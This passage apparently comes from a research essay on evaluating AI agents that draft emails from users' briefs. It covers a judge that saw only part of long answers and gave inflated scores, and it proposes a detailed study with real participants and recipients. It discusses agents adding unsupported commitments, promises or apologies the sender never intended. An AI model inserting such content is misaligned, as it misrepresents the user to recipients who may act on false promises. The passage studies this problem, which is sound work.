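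The judge also needs to see the whole message and the whole brief. To save money, the first version of the system in *Closed-Loop Agent Evaluation* gave its judges only the beginning and end of long answers, which for long reports was about 6% of the text. When the judges read everything, the score for the same 20 reports fell from 0.92 to 0.79. Most emails are short enough to judge in full, but an agent may have relied on a long thread, and a judge that sees only part of it could mistake a promise made in the thread for one the agent invented.

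### A study with real briefs

A useful study would start with messages that people actually need to send, since nobody has much at stake in an invented one. It could work like this:

1. Each of 900 participants chooses a message they need to write that week and types the brief they would give an agent.
2. Before seeing a draft, a random half answer questions about what they want to convey, including any reason, apology, new date or promise. They can answer "I hadn't thought about it". The other half answer the same questions afterwards, which shows how much the draft changes the answers.
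3. The researchers randomly assign the participants to three agents. One works only from the brief, another can also read the relevant email thread, and the third can read the thread and ask one question before writing.
4. Two people who don't know which agent wrote a message split it into units and label them. A model does the same separately, so that the researchers can see where it goes wrong.
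5. The participants review and edit the draft as they normally would. Only afterwards do they go through the original draft unit by unit, marking what they meant, what they hadn't meant but welcome, and what they would not want to send.

With 300 people per agent, the study could measure fairly common problems. If 10% of one agent's drafts contained an unsupported commitment, the margin of error would be about 3.4 percentage points. Measuring much rarer errors, such as an invented resignation, would require a larger study or briefs designed to provoke them.

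Comparing the drafts before and after users edit them would show how much drift the editing removes, and whether users catch an added promise more often than a missing "probably". The researchers should also have other people expand some of the same briefs, with the same access to the thread, because people add excuses and apologies too. An agent that adds no more than a helpful colleague would be doing fairly well.

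Recipients should also take part, with their consent and the sender's. They would read the agent's unedited message and list what they now believe and what they would do next. The researchers could then base the weights on these answers instead of inventing them. If Dana writes that she would tell her manager to expect the draft on Wednesday, the promise should count for much more than the apology. The researchers would have to tell her straight away that no draft is coming.
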